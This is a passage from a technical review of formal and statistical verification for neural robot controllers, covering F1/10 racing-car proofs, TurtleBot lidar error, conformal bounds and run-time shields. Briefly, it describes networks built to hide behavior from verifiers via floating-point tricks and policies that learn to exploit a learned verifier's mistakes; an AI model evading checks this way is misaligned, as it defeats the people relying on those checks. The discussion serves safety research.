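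This does not show that verification is useless, because some or all of the other five controllers may also satisfy the property in the model, even though Verisig could not prove it. A better test would compare verified controllers with controllers that provably violate the property, which the study does not include.

Verified controllers crashed six times in the covered hallway, even though the proof rules out crashes. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes in this condition to lidar faults they could not completely eliminate.

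In the uncovered hallway, the verified controllers seem to do better, with 67% of runs safe against 58% for the unverified ones. The training algorithm explains this difference, because five of the seven verified controllers were trained with TD3, compared with one of the five unverified ones. TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Verified and unverified TD3 controllers were equally safe, at 90% of runs, but the verified DDPG controllers did much worse than the unverified ones, with 2 safe runs out of 20 against 20 out of 40.

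These results don't show that verification makes DDPG controllers worse. Only two DDPG controllers were verified, and the four unverified ones ranged from no safe runs to eight out of ten. The ten runs of each controller also share its flaws, so the data are closer to 12 independent observations than to 120.

The difficulty of a proof may be informative even if its outcome is not, but the results could also reflect the choice of algorithm. Ivanov and colleagues regard a controller that needs smaller pieces as potentially less robust. All five verified TD3 controllers passed with 0.5 cm pieces and were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs, while the other seven controllers were safe in 31 of 70. Six of those seven were DDPG controllers. The seventh, a TD3 controller for which the software crashed, was also safe in nine of ten runs. Among the DDPG controllers, the two that passed with 0.2 cm pieces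 did worse than the four that had no proof even at 0.1 cm.

Simulations with faulty lidar point to the same difference between algorithms. When the researchers removed five random rays near the corner, two DDPG controllers stayed safe in 24% and 51% of runs, and two TD3 controllers in 75% and 83%. The DDPG controller that scored 24% had been verified but had no safe runs in the uncovered hallway. Its proof was correct for the modeled lidar, but the real lidar returned readings outside the model, so the third condition for an invariant set would also have failed. Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that tolerated the missing rays. Later studies of the car put such faults into the model itself. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022), for example, adds random noise to every ray.

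### The reach of closed-loop tools in 2025 and 2026

A proof about seven seconds of driving covers one corner, but the course repeats. If the car always leaves a corner in a state from which the next proof can start, the proofs combine into one that holds for any number of laps. The 2019 controllers would need at least one more proof, because the car approaches its second corner already at full speed. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, by Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, builds this idea into training by dividing the track into segments, such as straights and turns, and learning a controller for each. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also analyzes a simulated F1/10 car one track segment at a time.

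The general tools are still applied to small systems. In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, no controller has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The controllers receive quantities such as position, speed and angle directly, so the tools don't need a lidar model, which was the most demanding part of the F1/10 analysis. Four of the competition's problems show the current range. The times are for a complete proof on the same hardware.

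| Simulated task | Hidden units | Duration | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 128 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| The same task, set-based training | 128 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds an altitude | 192 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | 512 | 40 s | no proof | no result listed | no proof |

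The mobile robot and the spacecraft have controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The first two rows use the same robot, task and network size, and differ only in training. Set-based training updates the weights using a set of states around each state the robot visits. This made CORA's proof about 180 times faster and let CROWN-Reach split the starting range into 25 pieces instead of 640. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) goes further by computing reachable sets at each training iteration and rewarding policies whose sets meet the safety requirement. If the policy can still be retrained, training it with verification in mind may help more than a better verifier.

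The docking problem remains unsolved, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. JuliaReach could prove the property only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Frequent decisions also make proofs harder. In the cart-pole problem, a controller balances a pole for ten seconds and makes 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds. CORA proved this property only for a starting range reduced to 40% in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems barely changed from 2025, though JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them.

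One option for larger networks is to verify a smaller controller that follows their plans. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for reachability analysis at hundreds of neurons, while the motion planners it considers have millions. It therefore leaves the planner unverified and adds a small tracking controller that keeps the robot close to the planned path. The reachability proof covers this tracking for plans hundreds of steps long, and the system can then check each plan for safety.

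Shen and Chou's tool handles many more state variables. It computed reachable sets for a model of six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables, over 100 steps (two seconds of flight). This took 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor, and the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as those from sampling. The bounds were looser for a planar arm with ten joints, where the computed range of the hand's horizontal position after one second was 75% wider than the sampled range. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the excess to 53%.

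Shen and Chou also ran their planner on a real Kuka arm that pushed a T-shaped object across a surface. The planner computed reachable sets as the arm moved and updated its plan about ten times per second. This was a qualitative demonstration, with no count of successes and failures. The guarantee applies to a learned model of how the object moves, so it holds for the real object only if the model's errors stay within known bounds. They suggest measuring those errors and adding them to the reachable sets, and they list contact among the problems their method does not yet handle well.

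## How sensing and motion on the real robot defeat a correct proof

A proof about a policy starts from a sensor reading and ends with an action. For the physical robot to be safe, the reading must match the surroundings and the motors must carry out the action as modeled. Nothing else may move in the meantime, the property must cover the situation, and the robot's computer must compute the same scores as the verifier. Any of these conditions can fail even when the proof is correct, and the TurtleBot's published constants show how small the failure can be.

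### Fifteen millimeters of sensor error

The 0.185 m threshold in the TurtleBot's collision queries is the sum of 0.135 m for the robot's body and 0.05 m for one forward step, with no margin for error. Suppose an obstacle is 0.175 m ahead but the lidar reads 0.190 m. That reading is outside the region the verifier checked, so a policy that passed the check may still choose Forward. The step would leave the obstacle 0.125 m from the lidar, which counts as contact because it is 1 cm inside the 0.135 m allowed for the body.

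An error of that size is within the sensor's specification. Amir and colleagues describe a lidar with a range of 3.5 m, which matches the LDS-01 used on the TurtleBot 3. ROBOTIS's manual page, *LDS-01*, gives an accuracy of ±15 mm between 120 and 499 mm, and a precision of ±10 mm. Accuracy usually refers to the average error and precision to the scatter of repeated readings, so a reading could be 25 mm too long if both errors lengthen it. The figures apply to white objects, and dark furniture may well produce larger errors.

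One remedy is to define the dangerous region by true distance and then add the sensor error. To cover every obstacle between 0.135 and 0.185 m away, the query has to include readings from 0.12 m to 0.20 m, or to 0.21 m if both errors add up. The lower limit on the other six readings must also fall, because a side with exactly 0.2 m of clearance may read 0.185 m. If a forward step can overshoot by 10%, the upper limit rises by another 5 mm. The wider queries should still take only seconds. Any policy that failed the original queries would also fail the wider ones, because they contain the original region.

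The real TurtleBot has more clearance than this arithmetic suggests. Amir and colleagues give its dimensions as 138 by 178 mm, and a rectangle of that size extends at most 113 mm from its center, so the 0.135 m allowance includes about 22 mm of slack. In the example, the physical robot would stop before it touched the obstacle.

The two policies that passed all six queries have a much larger margin for sensor error. In the bravery search, neither moved toward an obstacle straight ahead that was closer than about 0.42 m, so a 25 mm error there would hardly matter. The bravery score therefore also roughly measures tolerance to sensor error, and ranking by bravery favors the policy that tolerates less error.

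Changing the sensor changes the numbers even if the network stays the same. ROBOTIS lists another TurtleBot 3 lidar with a minimum range of 0.16 m, which could not measure the lower half of the interval from 0.135 to 0.185 m. A third model in the ROBOTIS manual measures from 0.05 m, with an error of ±0.01 m below 1 m.

### A chair leg between two beams

An obstacle can also escape the lidar entirely. Amir and colleagues describe the network's seven lidar inputs as individual beams, 30° apart. At a distance of 0.185 m, the gap between neighboring beams is

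2 × 0.185 × sin 15° = 0.096 m.

Suppose a round chair leg, 3 cm thick, stands midway between the lidar's front beam at 0° and the next beam at 30°, with its center 0.185 m from the lidar. The leg spans roughly 10° to 20°, so both beams miss it. All seven readings may be at their maximum, and Forward is then a sensible choice. After one 5 cm step, the leg spans about 14° to 27° and is still between the beams. The robot hits it on the next step, because the robot is 178 mm wide and the leg is less than 5 cm from the robot's center line.

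Adding a margin for sensor error does not help here, because every reading is accurate. A property that forbade Forward for these readings would also forbid it in an empty room.

The LDS-01 takes a reading at every degree, and about nine of these would hit the leg. The control software could therefore give the network the shortest reading in each 30° sector instead. The sliding window would still work, since a 30° turn moves each sector exactly onto the next. However, the leg straddles two sectors, so both of their readings would drop to 0.17 m. The three collision queries allow only one reading below 0.2 m, so none of them would cover this case. This change would require new queries, and probably new training, because the meaning of the network's inputs would change.

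### Steps, turns and moving obstacles

The loop queries carry lidar readings over from one step to the next, which is valid only if every turn is exactly 30° and the lidar sits on the robot's axis of rotation. A lidar 3 cm off the axis would move about 1.6 cm during each turn. If the robot turned 31° each time, 12 turns would leave it 12° past its starting direction. An UNSAT answer to a full-cycle query therefore rules out endless turning only for a robot whose readings shift exactly as modeled.

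The LDS-01 completes about five scans per second, so a reading may also be 0.2 seconds old when the policy uses it. The delay doesn't matter if the robot stops between steps and nothing in the room moves. But a robot moving steadily at 0.2 m/s would cover 4 cm in that time, which is most of a forward step.

The delay matters much more if the obstacle is moving. Amir and colleagues treat the surroundings as fixed in their queries and leave moving objects to future work. Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1 m/s while the robot takes a forward step at 0.2 m/s. The step lasts 0.25 seconds and the reading is already 0.2 seconds old, so the person is 45 cm closer by the end of the step than when the reading was taken. The robot also moves 5 cm during the step, so a reading of 0.6 m leaves an actual distance of 0.1 m. Raising the threshold would not be enough, because a robot that turns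 on the spot stays in the person's way. Thumm and Althoff's layer for robot arms avoids this problem by requiring only that the arm be at rest when a person touches it.

### The arithmetic of the deployed network

Most verifiers analyze a network as a function of exact real numbers, but the robot's computer rounds after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0.

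In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2^24 and then subtracting 2^24 gives 0, because the sum is rounded to 2^24. The same calculation gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and subtracting 2^24 before adding 1 gives 1 in both formats. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the guarantees of two verifiers.

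Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this difference. They took a handwritten-digit classifier and added units that detect the number format or the order of additions and change the network's answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested missed the change triggered by the number format. They also missed the hardest of three changes triggered by the order of additions, although none of the eight hardware and software setups in the study activated it.

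This is a serious concern for someone who downloads a network from an untrusted source, but it is probably the least important failure in this section for a TurtleBot policy trained in the ordinary way. With 483 weights and biases, rounding should matter only when two scores are almost equal. A query can exclude such near-ties by requiring Forward to score below another action by a small amount, such as 0.001. The margin that Amir and colleagues used does the opposite and allows Forward to have the highest score. Szász and colleagues add that bound propagation can be sound for the deployed network if the hardware always performs the operations in the same known order and the verifier uses that order and the same rounding rules.

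### A noise model from the racing car's recordings

The failures described so far involve small errors or gaps in what the sensor detects. The reflections that made the F1/10 car crash can cause much larger errors, such as a wall 1 m away suddenly reading as 5 m. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) tried to account for these reflections in the proof, using 115 of the runs that Ivanov and colleagues had recorded.

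The recordings contained lidar scans but not the car's positions. The researchers estimated the positions with a particle filter, which tracks many candidate positions and keeps those that best fit the scans. They then calculated the ideal scan for each position and marked a ray as corrupted if the real reading differed from the ideal one by more than a threshold. They trained a neural network to predict, from the position and the ideal scan, which of the 21 rays would be corrupted. The noise model sets those rays to the maximum range and leaves the others unchanged. They trained a second network, the denoiser, to turn a corrupted scan back into an ideal one before the scan reaches the policy.

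Waite and colleagues trained five noise models of increasing size. The largest reproduced the pattern of corrupted rays in all the recorded scans, but the proof used a smaller one, with five layers of 100 units, which got at least one ray wrong in 13% of scans. The proof therefore does not cover even all the recorded data. At the same error rate, about nine of the 70 scans in a seven-second run would differ from the model on average.

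To test the noise model, Waite and colleagues simulated all 12 controllers without the denoiser and compared the share of safe runs with the share in real runs. They describe the results as very close, but for the noise model used in the proof, the two shares differ by 15 percentage points on average. The largest difference is for a DDPG controller that was safe in 40% of real runs and 88% of simulated ones. It had only ten real runs, but if its true rate were 88%, four or fewer safe runs would occur only about once in 2,500 sets of ten. Two other DDPG controllers had no safe real runs but were safe in 16% and 29% of simulated ones. The model reproduces the broad pattern of crashes but overestimates the safety of some of the worst controllers.

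Verisig then proved that one TD3 controller, with the denoiser, takes the corner safely from any point in a 20 cm starting range. The reflections made this proof far harder than the original. It split the starting range into 8,236 pieces, each at most 0.025 mm wide, compared with 5 mm in the original. Each piece took about three hours on average, for a total of 2.8 years of computing time.

The proof ends partway down the second hallway, where the recordings end and the researchers no longer consider the noise model reliable. They also had too little data to set any aside for testing. A different hallway, with metal in other places, would need new recordings, a new noise model and a new proof.

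### Statistical bounds on perception error

A proof can allow for any perception error up to a measured limit instead of predicting each corrupted lidar ray. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model of the F1/10 car with a different control system. A neural network and a particle filter estimate how far the car is from its intended path, and a simple rule steers fully left or fully right. The proof needs only a limit on the estimate's error, so it can leave out the lidar and the network.

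The researchers generated 4,000 runs and used half of them to set the error limits. Errors are largest near the corner, so a single limit for the whole track would be too loose on the straights. The researchers therefore used 1,000 of these runs to divide the track into regions with an optimization algorithm. They used the other 1,000 to set a limit for each region by conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a bound for a new run. The method takes the largest error in each run within the region, sorts these values and picks one near the top as the limit.

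Splitting a total allowance of 5% equally among nine regions gives each region 0.56%. If all 1,000 runs pass through a region, its limit is the fifth-largest error value. Because the allowances add up to 5%, a new run stays within all the limits with probability at least 95%. Verisig then computes every trajectory that errors within those limits could produce.

Among the versions whose limits varied by region, the one with the tightest reachable sets had 97.5% of its 2,000 test runs stay within the limits. Its proof guaranteed that the car would stay at least 20.95 cm from every wall. The best guaranteed distance with limits that varied over time instead was 19.99 cm, about a centimeter less.

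The 95% guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the runs that set the limits. In a second test, a simulated car had to climb a hill using camera images with added blur, which its vision network had not seen in training. The limits still held in about 95% of test runs, but only because the runs that set them had the same blur. A new controller can also break the guarantee, because it may drive the car into positions that the old one avoided. The algorithm gives regions without data the lowest limit among their neighbors, which is harmless only if the car rarely goes there.

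### Robot models that contain every recording

The same approach works for motion. A model is "reachset conformant" if, at each moment, the set of outputs it can reach contains every output the real robot can produce. A proof that the model can't reach a wall then holds for the robot too. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) applied this definition to physical robots and turned it into an optimization problem of making the model's sets as small as possible while still containing the measurements.

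For the TurtleBot, the calculation could be very simple. Suppose someone measured 99 forward steps and found lengths between 4.7 and 5.2 cm. The smallest model that contains them all is a 5 cm step with an error between −0.3 and +0.2 cm. With 15 mm of sensor error, the collision threshold becomes

0.135 + 0.052 + 0.015 = 0.202 m.

If the next step comes from the same conditions, the chance that it is longer than all 99 is at most 1 in 100.

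Real robots have many states and interacting errors. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) presents ConfID, a method that adds uncertainty to the starting state, inputs, motion and measurements of an existing linear or nonlinear model. A linear program finds the smallest amounts of uncertainty that account for the recorded data. ConfID can enforce reachset conformance or either of two stricter conditions.

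Reachset conformance checks each moment separately, so it can allow sequences that never happen. In one example, a single nudge moves a resting pendulum to an angle of either a or −a, where it stays for the next measurement. Either angle is possible at each measurement, but the pendulum never moves from a to −a. A reachset-conformant model may still allow that sequence. This doesn't weaken a proof that the pendulum never goes beyond a in either direction, but it could matter for a property about sequences, such as a robot turning left and then right.

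Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each complete sequence of outputs. Simulation conformance also requires it to reproduce the sequence of internal states, which someone has to measure. Lützow and colleagues tested all three conditions on two simulated systems and on data from an industrial robot. Their models covered new behavior more reliably than simpler methods did, with similar or smaller sets.

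They also bounded the probability that a model fails to cover new behavior. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) had fitted such a model to real data from an automated vehicle but made no mathematical claim about unseen data. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) extended the approach to robots that touch things. Its model switches between simple linear motions and includes uncertainty in both the motion and the switch. Tang and Althoff tested it on two robots with three degrees of freedom each.

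None of this covers conditions absent from the recordings. Steps measured on a hard floor are weak evidence of how the robot will move on carpet, where the wheels may slip. But a single measured step outside the interval shows that the model is wrong, so an engineer can check the assumption once the robot is in use.

### Whether network proofs still matter

One reading of these failures is that proofs about networks are nearly irrelevant to physical safety, and that engineers would do better to spend their time on a better sensor. The decisive errors on the F1/10 car came from the lidar, and in the covered hallway the verified controllers were no safer than the others. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), an earlier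 version of the work by Geng and colleagues, argues that the results of purely formal verification are meaningful in practice only if the models of the environment are realistic.

A proof can also be read as identifying exactly what the engineer still has to measure. A crash could otherwise be due to the policy, the lidar, the wheels or the floor, but the proof settles what the policy chooses for a stated set of readings, which leaves quantities such as range error and step length to measure. The verifier can also calculate how much error the policy tolerates, as the bravery search did almost incidentally. Network verification may become more useful as environment models improve, because those models are often networks too. In the proof by Waite and colleagues, the networks took about 42% of the computing time, compared with roughly 10% in the original F1/10 study.

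The second reading is convincing for errors with a known limit. A range error of 25 mm or a step that is 5 mm too long only slightly enlarges the region to verify, and a good policy can still pass. The reading is much weaker when the error removes the obstacle from the input. No property of the network can make the TurtleBot avoid a chair leg that none of its beams hits. The reflections on the F1/10 are an intermediate case, because the remaining rays may still reveal the wall, and the denoiser relies on them. Waite and colleagues verified the car with the denoiser but left testing the benefit on a real platform to future work.

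## Statistical testing compared with proof

A trial on a real TurtleBot can include problems that nobody thought to model, such as a chair leg between two lidar beams, an outdated lidar reading, or a step that carries the robot too far. But each trial covers only one situation, so how much a series of trials establishes depends on how many there are and how they were chosen.

### What a series of successes establishes

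If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n.

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A robot that crashes about once in every six or seven runs could still complete 18 runs without a collision, which would be a respectable result for a hardware study. To decide whether a policy is reliable enough to deploy, *CORE-RL* (2026) uses a related bound that allows for some failures. One failure in 100 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 2.95% to 4.7%.

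The bound covers only the conditions that the trials sampled, so 3,000 successes in one hallway don't bound the failure rate in another. It also requires independent trials, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. If all 18 runs take place on one cloudy afternoon, they count as only one trial of how daylight affects the sensors.

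The researcher must also choose the policy before the trials begin. If each of the 780 TurtleBot policies crashed in 15.3% of runs, about 39 of them would still complete 18 runs without a crash. Someone who picked one of those 39 and quoted the bound would be misled.

### ROVER's rules for a TurtleBot

Counting crashes misses faults such as wobbling all the way to the target. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) tested policies using only recordings of what the robot did. They checked the recordings against rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on behavior over time, such as "if this happens, that must follow within 50 steps". For each run, a program computes a number called robustness, which is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. The size of the number is the margin by which the run obeys or breaks the rule.

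The researchers trained a TurtleBot3 policy for 500 episodes and recorded 100 simulated runs. They then added a penalty for jerky turning, raised the penalty for being close to obstacles, trained for a few hundred more episodes and tested again.

| Rule | Runs that obeyed it before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|
| After starting a sharp turn, turn gently again within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Reach the target within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
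| After coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle, move away within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The gains are too large to be sampling error. For the turning rule, the 95% intervals are roughly 4–16% before and 27–46% after. Their cause is less clear. Sakano and colleagues describe the first policy as under-trained and did not train a comparison policy with the old rewards for the same length of time, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

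The worst cases improved less consistently. The worst violation of the 800-step rule was about half as severe after retraining, but the worst violations of the other two rules hardly changed. In the worst run under the obstacle rule, the retrained robot got no farther than 0.28 m from an obstacle in the 50 steps allowed, compared with 0.27 m before. In a racing game the researchers also used, the share of runs that obeyed a rule about staying on the track rose from 8% to 99%, but the worst violation was as severe as before.

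ROVER provides no guarantees about future runs. It reports percentages without confidence bounds, and Sakano and colleagues state that it does not address coverage or rare events.

The researchers also ran both policies on a real TurtleBot3, at half speed in a 2.5 m square. Both reached the target, and the retrained policy took a smoother path, although it turned more often than it had in simulation. The abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation from this real-world test, but that figure is the 27-point gain in simulation, from 9% to 36%. The paper gives no success rate for the physical robot. The abstract's average gain of 43.8% across six rules is also too high, apparently because it counts this rule's gain as 53 points, a figure from a table caption. With the 27-point gain, the average is 39.5 points.

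### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking uses simulated trials to give a statistical guarantee about how often a policy fails. The user chooses an allowed failure probability and a confidence level, and the checker simulates random scenarios and checks each for violations. To show with 99% confidence that a policy fails at most 1% of the time, a single test needs 459 successes in a row, because a policy that fails 1% of the time would have just under a 1% chance of doing so.

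*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, published in August 2026, builds this check into training. The method starts with a small region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably stable under a simplified model. It trains a neural policy in that region with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the network's weights, simulates whole runs and shifts the weights toward the changes that scored best. If the checker finds violations, the method adds those scenarios to the training set. If the policy passes, the method enlarges the region and repeats the process.

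The researchers applied the method to a cart-pole and to a quadrotor whose policy controls all four rotors directly. The checker sampled starting states evenly from the region, and a more robust version of each policy also had to handle random errors in its sensor readings and motor commands. The method guarantees with 99% confidence that, over runs of a fixed length, at most 1% of such simulated scenarios either break a limit on position, speed or angle, or earn less than a stated reward.

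The final regions were 6.14 times as large by volume as the provably stable ones for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. Both figures amount to an average stretch of about 57% in each dimension, because the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has 12. Sampling the quadrotor's region uniformly overrepresents difficult starting states, since 72% of the volume of a 12-dimensional ellipsoid lies in the outer tenth of its radius. The 1% limit therefore doesn't measure how often the quadrotor would fail in ordinary flight.

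Four policies trained with a standard DRL algorithm and its variants failed the check on both systems. Their violation rates in the enlarged regions ranged from 7% to 20% for the cart-pole and from 15% to 54% for the quadrotor, although their training rewards had leveled off at similar values.

Checking one candidate after another could eventually let a bad policy through. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), which introduced the underlying method, reports that a policy must pass well over 1,000 scenarios in a row. A policy that fails 1% of the time would have a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000, so more than 200 such policies could be tested before the combined risk of accepting one reached 1%.

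On the physical cart-pole, the robust policy settled within 58 to 86 control steps, or less than two seconds, from every starting position, with or without a large fan blowing at it. The policy trained without noise also kept the pole up but usually took ten times as long to settle. Both quadrotor policies completed a course of waypoints with and without the fan, while the linear controller failed when the fan was on. The study does not report the number of hardware runs, so a failure bound cannot be calculated from these results.

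Some policies passed the check but still failed in further tests. A cart-pole policy from the first stage of training, which had passed for its smaller region, failed to stabilize the system in the deployment tests. Two first-stage quadrotor policies failed in a more detailed simulator. The researchers conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for the real robot.

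### Why the guarantee stops at the simulator

Running more simulated trials does not correct an error that all of them share. Suppose a policy fails in 0.1% of simulated runs but in 10% of real ones because the simulator models friction incorrectly. A million simulated runs would give a very precise estimate of the 0.1% rate but no information about the 10% rate. *A particle swarm optimization with a reduced-subspace trust-region safeguard* (2026), which tunes controllers for contact tasks, acknowledges that its exact bound gives no guarantee for other contact models or physical hardware.

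*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, shows the problem on a real quadrotor. The researchers trained two kinds of policy in simulation and required the same guarantee of at most 1% violations with 99% confidence. One kind was a neural network alone, and the other added a network's output to that of a fixed linear controller. All ten combined quadrotor policies passed, compared with seven of the ten network-only policies, and the combined policies had larger verified regions on average.

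The researchers then flew the best policy of each kind. The plain network completed the course, but both versions of the combined policy crashed, one acting 50 times per second and the other 100. If the 1% limit had held for the real aircraft and each version had flown once, the chance of both crashing would have been at most 1 in 10,000.

Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which relies on an approximate model of the quadrotor. In the manufacturer's simulator, where that model was more accurate, the combined policy had done better than the plain one. The result also weakens the August study's case for judging readiness by the size of the verified region, because the policy that crashed was the kind with larger regions.

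Trials on the robot avoid this problem because they include the real friction and the real sensors. But at one minute each, 3,000 trials would take 50 hours without a break, and someone would have to reset the scene each time. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, reduce the number of real trials by repeating each one in simulation. Their basic estimate is

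real performance ≈ average of many simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

If the simulator's average score is 0.90 but real scores average 0.12 lower across the pairs, the estimate is 0.78. The uncertainty in the correction depends on the real trials, so extra simulation helps only up to a point. In tests with a real arm that picked up toy kitchen items, the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20–25% when real and simulated scores were moderately or strongly correlated, but gave no reduction when the correlation was about zero.

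In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) first use hardware to find a limit on the simulator's error that holds with at least a given probability. They add that error to the model and verify the controller in simulation. The guarantee extends to the robot provided that the limit still holds in the conditions the robot meets. They tried the procedure on a quadruped and on the Robotarium, a set of small wheeled robots.

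### Rare failures, large policies and cost

Proof is most clearly better than testing when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, a robot would need about three million trials without a failure, or 5.7 years of one-minute runs. A complete verifier finds a violating input however little of the region it occupies. Even a directed search can't replace it, since gradient attacks missed a third of the TurtleBot policies' collision violations. However, a proof doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a common one, which sampling would find quickly.

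Sampling suits large policies because the tester only has to run the network, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. Curcio and colleagues certified a policy for a simulated humanoid that has to run without falling, a far more complex system than any in the 2026 closed-loop competition. They also checked 25 publicly available policies for four simulated walking robots, and 19 failed.

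A single-step proof needs no simulator, but it doesn't establish where the robot will end up. A closed-loop proof depends on its equations for the robot and sensors just as statistical model checking depends on its simulator. Sampling has a practical advantage because it works with any simulator that runs, including one too complicated for reachability analysis.

Whether statistical testing or proof takes less computing time depends on what is being established. An exact collision query on a TurtleBot policy takes seconds, probably less than 1,000 full simulated runs would take. For whole trajectories, sampling a finished policy usually takes far less computing time than proof. Training a policy until it passes the tests can take much more. The robust quadrotor policy in the August study took 31.5 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or as much as 3.6 years of processor time including training,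 compared with the 2.8 years that Waite and colleagues needed to prove that one racing-car controller could take one corner.

### Two meanings of "verifier"

Vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, often have billions of parameters. Nobody can check exactly whether such a network satisfies "put the mug in the sink", because the network is too large and the instruction has no precise definition in terms of pixels. Researchers judge the network's behavior instead. *No Free Checker*, the September 2026 survey, covers about 150 methods for doing this and calls them all verifiers.

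In RoboArena, people compare two policies without knowing which is which. LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, determines success by applying a fixed rule to the objects' positions. This works because the simulation provides exact positions, while a real robot has to estimate them from its cameras. AutoEval therefore uses a trained classifier to decide whether a real robot has succeeded, which allows tests to run unattended for 24 hours. SAFE monitors a policy's internal signals as it acts and raises an alarm when they resemble those of past failures.

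A formal verifier's result covers a whole region of inputs, and a mistaken UNSAT means the tool has a bug or has left out something such as rounding. The survey's verifiers score one action, run or policy at a time, and some mistaken scores are expected. The survey describes general-purpose AI models that classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Another learned verifier was eight percentage points less accurate on AI-generated videos than on real recordings of the same tasks. Training a policy to maximize its verifier's score can make such errors more common, because the policy may learn behaviors that the verifier wrongly accepts.

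The survey does include some formal proofs, such as those showing that a safety filter keeps a modeled robot within a safe set of states, whatever action the policy outputs. Like Thumm and Althoff's stopping layer, such a filter leaves the policy itself unverified. The survey also notes that experiments with one such filter used a neural network to represent the safe set but omitted the proof that this network needed.

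Errors in scoring also affect the statistical bound. If a learned verifier approves 100 runs out of 100, the 2.95% limit applies to the rate at which it rejects runs, not to the rate at which the robot fails. If the verifier misses half of all failures, the limit on the robot's true failure rate is 5.9%. This calculation requires the verifier's miss rate, but according to the survey, researchers rarely report the error rate of the check they used to measure success.

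## Verified regions combined with run-time correction

Nearly every policy in these studies violates some safety property, and finding the violation does not make the robot safe. A shield can help while the robot runs by checking each proposed action against a set of rules and replacing any action that breaks them. Thumm and Althoff's stopping layer for robot arms works in a similar way. Several studies use a network verifier to mark the inputs on which the shield is unnecessary.

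### Switching the shield off where the policy is safe

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies for each of two simulated navigation tasks and kept the best five per task. In one task, Particle World, a square agent moves up, down, left or right among walls. None of the five policies for this task collided in 100 test runs, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them, and further runs produced collision rates of 0.2% to 0.6%.

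A conventional shield reduced those rates to zero, but it made the runs 31 to 40 times slower to compute because it checked every action against 1,000 logical formulas. It replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions. That is still far more replacements than there were collisions without the shield, perhaps because a blocked agent often proposes the same forbidden move again at the next step.

The researchers therefore mapped in advance where the shield is needed. ε-ProVe first divides the input space into boxes and uses sampling to label them safe or unsafe. Marabou then checks the boxes labeled safe and any box with a counterexample is relabeled unsafe. A Particle World policy has about 60,000 unsafe boxes, and searching them all at every step could use up the time saved, so a clustering algorithm merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs, which only makes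 the shield run more often than necessary. During a run, the shield checks the policy's action only if the input lies in an unsafe box.

For Particle World, the Marabou step took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy, and everything else took at most 13 minutes. The times below are multiples of the computing time without a shield.

| Policies | Shield always on | Steps on which the guided shield was active | Guided shield |
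|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World (5) | 31–40 | 29–45% | 13–22 |
| Mapless navigation (2) | 4.4–4.8 | 53–62% | 3.5–3.6 |
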